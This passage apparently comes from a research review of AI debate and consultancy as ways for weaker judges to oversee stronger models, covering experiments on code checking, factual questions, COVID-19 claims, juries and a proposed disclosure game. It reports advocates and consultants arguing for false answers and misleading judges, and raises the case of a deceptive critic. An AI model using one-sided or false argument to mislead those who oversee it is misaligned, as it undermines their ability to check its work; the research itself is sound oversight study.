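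All five pairs met a condition that is easy to confuse with the first. The stronger model in each pair was better at recognizing correct solutions than at producing them, solving 60% to 74% of problems and checking solutions with 76% to 91% accuracy. In the two pairs where debate failed, however, the judge without a critic was already about as good a checker as the critic, so the critic had little to add.

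The evidence for the second condition is less clear. In the two unsuccessful pairs, judges checked much less when a critic was present, yet their verdicts got no worse, as would be expected if they relied on a critic about as good as themselves instead of doing their own work. In the successful pairs, judges with a critic came within 3 points of the critic's macro-F1, but judges who simply copied the critic would have matched it too. High rates of checking make copying unlikely, although the figures cover only correct verdicts, and the judges in these pairs had checked just as often without a critic. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether a better critic would help a judge who didn't check.

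Checking the critic would matter more if the critic were deceptive, because a judge that copies the critic does well only while the critic is reliable. These critics chose their own position and were not trained to win verdicts.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and that they cannot fully separate their two conditions from more general differences in ability. By a rough calculation, a measure unrelated to the results would still rank the three successful pairs above the other two one time in ten, and the researchers considered several measures. The two pairs without a significant gain may still have had a small one, because the experiment could reliably detect only gains of at least about 3 to 5 points.

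### When skeptical instructions backfire

The size of the gain also depended on the judge's instructions. Elasky and colleagues originally told the judge to treat the proposer's defense as biased, work through an example of its own, and name a specific failing input before calling a solution wrong, but also to lean toward "correct" when in doubt. They then removed all of these instructions for the pair led by Qwen3.5-122B, and separately replaced the judge with a copy of that larger model.

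| Judge | Instructions | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Debate scored about the same in every row, but consultancy improved, so debate's gain over consultancy shrank and was no longer significant in the last row (p = 0.12). About half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from instructions that had led the smaller judge to overrule correct solutions in consultancy. In a sample of debates where the judge had changed a right verdict to a wrong one, it tended to invent counterexamples, often making arithmetic mistakes.

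Developers may not be able to fix a judge by telling it to be suspicious. In disclosure theory, a skeptical receiver only has to imagine the worst thing a sender could be hiding. A judge that doubts a program has to find an actual fault, and if it cannot do so reliably, it may doubt correct programs too. But simpler instructions are not always better. They lowered macro-F1 for gpt-oss-20B, partly because that judge then produced more verdicts that the researchers' software could not read.

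Rebuttals added no measurable benefit in any pair. Where debate helped, verdicts based only on the critic's opening agreed with verdicts after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A second consultant did not help either. In a preliminary test on code, where two proposers each wrote and defended their own solution without seeing the other's, macro-F1 rose by a nonsignificant 2 points for the larger judge and fell by nearly 6 points for the smaller one.

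In Arnesen and colleagues' hidden-passage experiment, by contrast, double consultancy achieved most of what debate achieved. The second advocate supplied quotations that the judge could not otherwise see. When the judge can already see everything, a second advocate who only argues for another solution adds no evidence and does not check the first advocate's argument, so the judge still has no one looking for the error.

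Critics can also expose errors in the researchers' answer key. In earlier work on BigCodeBench, a different set of programming tasks, the judge's rate of false acceptances reached 90% in debate, compared with 30% when it saw only a solution. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tasks. One task called for a series of dates that included both the start and the end, so January 1 to 10 should give ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. An automated review found at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes in such experiments may therefore be correct decisions.

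### Judges who already have an opinion

Carro and colleagues published a larger comparison of human and model judges in October 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 factual questions about ten technologies, relying on what it knew rather than on a hidden passage. One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The correct statement was that the government banned such flights, and the false statement was that it had funded early research and then lost interest.

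The false statements were consistent with a mistaken general belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers first asked people about the general belief, then recruited roughly equal numbers who held the true and false versions. The study had 507 participants under five protocols. Those in the basic debate condition gave an answer, read a single debate with three turns per side, and answered again. Those in the consultancy condition questioned one advocate.

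Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The final scores are closer together than the changes suggest, because the debate group started 10 points lower. The percentages imply about 92 people in debate and 80 in consultancy, so the 9-point difference between the final scores has a margin of error of about ±15 points. The debate group also started below 50% on questions with two answers, so its accuracy would tend to rise even if its members simply guessed again.

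People in another group, who read a debate before discussing it with others, improved from 52.0% to 63.0%. This offers some support, although the improvement was not significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.118). There is therefore reasonable evidence that debate helped these human judges, but weaker evidence that it beat consultancy. After the debate, people answered a different question on the same technology correctly 58.4% of the time, which is not reliably above chance.

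Results for model judges were inconsistent. The first two columns below show the judges' accuracy before and after debate when they were not told what to believe. For the last two, the researchers gave the judge a belief by writing in its instructions that it held the true general view (in half the cases) or the false one (in the other half). Asterisks mark significant changes.

| Judge | Own view, before | Own view, after | Planted view, before | Planted view, after |
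|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4%* | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 53.8% | 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 52.3% | 50.8% |

Three small open models also became less accurate on average when they started from their own view. The worst case was Gemma 3 4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy in consultancy as well, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so debate was not clearly worse for that judge.

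These figures alone don't show that people follow debates better than models do. The models already knew most of the answers, so they had fewer wrong answers for a debate to correct. Suppose a debate corrects half of the judges who start out wrong and misleads a tenth of those who start out right. Accuracy would rise by 25 points in a group that starts at 41%, but fall by 1 point in a group that starts at 85%.

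Planting false beliefs avoided this problem by bringing the models' starting accuracy close to 50%. Among judges with a planted false belief, debate raised accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lowered it from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. These judges may have been following instructions instead of weighing arguments. Unlike people who hold a false belief, they were told to answer from an assigned point of view. They were also told to change their minds for a sufficiently strong reason, and Carro and colleagues admit that the two instructions may conflict.

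### Compared with the COVID-19 study

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues found a more uniform advantage for debate. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics of the scientific consensus. Each person judged several claims after reading arguments by GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

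Rahman and colleagues report results separately for correct and incorrect consultants, so we can calculate how often judges believed each. Human judges' final answers agreed with 84% of the correct consultants and 63% of the incorrect ones. That 63% is much higher than the 40% for incorrect human consultants in the New York University experiment. When judges started with the right answer and a consultant argued against it, half switched to the wrong one.

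This hurt people with mainstream views most. Their final accuracy was 71.1% in debate and about 56% in consultancy. Skeptics' accuracy was 69.0% in debate and 64.3% in consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.2). A one-sided case about a detail, such as how well a homemade mask filters particles, could still mislead people whose general views were sound.

The two studies' results differ more for model judges. GPT-4o judged 69.8% of the COVID-19 debates correctly, about the same as people. Its accuracy reached 78.5% when its instructions included a participant's age, politics and beliefs and the debaters knew them too. Rahman and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy for every model judge they tried, while Carro and colleagues found no such advantage for Claude Sonnet 4, the only model they tested in both protocols. The studies also measured success differently.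 The 2024 experiment by Kenton and colleagues showed that beating consultancy is easier than improving on the judge's unaided answers.

Having sources to cite may also have helped the COVID-19 debaters, because a judge can learn something new from a source. That would fit the pattern across all these experiments, in which debate helps most when the advocates know something the judge does not. The human judges in the study by Carro and colleagues also fit this pattern, since most people know little about mirror-image molecules or exascale computers.

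### Juries

If judges err independently, combining their verdicts should improve accuracy. When each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 65% of the time, and a majority vote of seven is right 71% of the time.

Among people, majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues calculated these votes from answers that individuals had already given. Letting people discuss the debate for a few minutes did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

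Panels of three or seven models improved accuracy only slightly. The judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each with a planted belief that was either true or false. The true belief was in the majority on half the panels, so a majority vote that followed the planted beliefs would be right 50% of the time. After debate, panels of three were right 53.8% of the time and panels of seven 56.3%. Requiring three copies to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority switched sides even when they were right. In panels of three without that requirement, 25.8% of minority judges with the true belief switched to the majority's side, compared with 17.7% of those with the false one.

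Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed different models and personal backgrounds, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Because the panels varied both at once, the result does not show which kind of variety mattered.

### Language models as receivers in a disclosure game

None of these experiments measured what a model infers when a sender could have shown evidence but didn't, and acceptance rates alone cannot show this. A direct test would have a language model play the receiver in a game like the one with five numbers. I have found no published experiment of this kind, though one may exist.

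The closest work is about evidence that receivers do see. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models act as the court in old criminal trials from London. The prosecution revealed the evidence in three stages, and the models estimated the probability of guilt after each. In trials where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, the larger models' estimates matched those from Bayes' rule moderately well, and the smaller models' estimates matched less well.

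Cheng and colleagues also instructed models to be biased according to specified rules, one of which had the same form as the naivete formula. Large models could follow such rules fairly well, and small ones improved with training. But the rule applied to testimony that the court had heard, and by the end of each trial the court had seen everything, so the model never had to infer anything from missing information. A receiver could respond correctly to every piece of testimony and still infer nothing from a missing witness.

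The Chameleon Game, a party game, comes closer to hidden information. All the players but one know a secret word, and everyone tries to say something that proves they know it without giving it away. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) reports that models could sometimes identify the uninformed player, who could in turn often guess the word from their remarks. The informed players gave away so much that they would have won more often by saying nothing informative. They would then have had a 1 in 4 chance of picking out the right player and a 15 in 16 chance that this player failed to guess the word, or a 23% chance of winning overall. However, this result shows that the models concealed information poorly, which is different from failing to infer what others are concealing. The game also doesn't allow players to stay silent.

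A proper test needs versions of the game in which silence means different things. Suppose that in the first two versions, programmed senders with proof show a 3, 4 or 5 and hide a 1 or 2. Every sender has proof in the first version, while half of them have it in the second, whatever their number. In the third, a computer hides numbers at random. The table shows the guess each kind of receiver would make after silence.

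| Receiver | Every sender has proof | Half have proof | Hidden at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.5 | 2.57 | 3 |
| Half naive (χ = 0.5) | 2.25 | 2.79 | 3 |
| Fully naive | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Assumes the worst | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle figure for the correct receiver, 2.57, is an average over two groups of senders. For every five senders without proof, whose numbers average 3, there are two who are hiding a 1 or a 2, so the average is (5 × 3 + 2 × 1.5) / 7 = 2.57. The instructions would have to state exactly which senders have proof, because without this information a model that guessed high might be reasoning correctly.

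Experimenters would need more than one version, because a model trained on text about disclosure games may have learned that silence means the worst. Such a model would look almost perfectly rational when every sender has proof, and its mistake would show only in the other two versions. Experimenters could make memorized answers less useful by changing the range of numbers, making some numbers more likely than others, or having senders who want a low guess, which would make silence a sign of a high number.

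Each model should play once knowing the senders' rule and once knowing only what the senders want, to separate trouble interpreting silence from trouble predicting senders. Rounds in which the sender reveals the number would identify models that misunderstand the game, as they did for people in the experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin. All runs of one model share the same training, so a thousand runs are not equivalent to testing a thousand people. The experiment would need many different models to show how naive language models are in general, or whether they divide into careful and careless receivers as people seem to.

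The same models could then judge consultancies about hidden passages. If the models with a high χ in the number game also believe wrong consultants most often, naivete about silence is a plausible cause, and practice with feedback might reduce it. If a model interprets silence correctly in the number game but still believes wrong consultants, the cause is more likely how it reads quotations or what it expects a story to contain.
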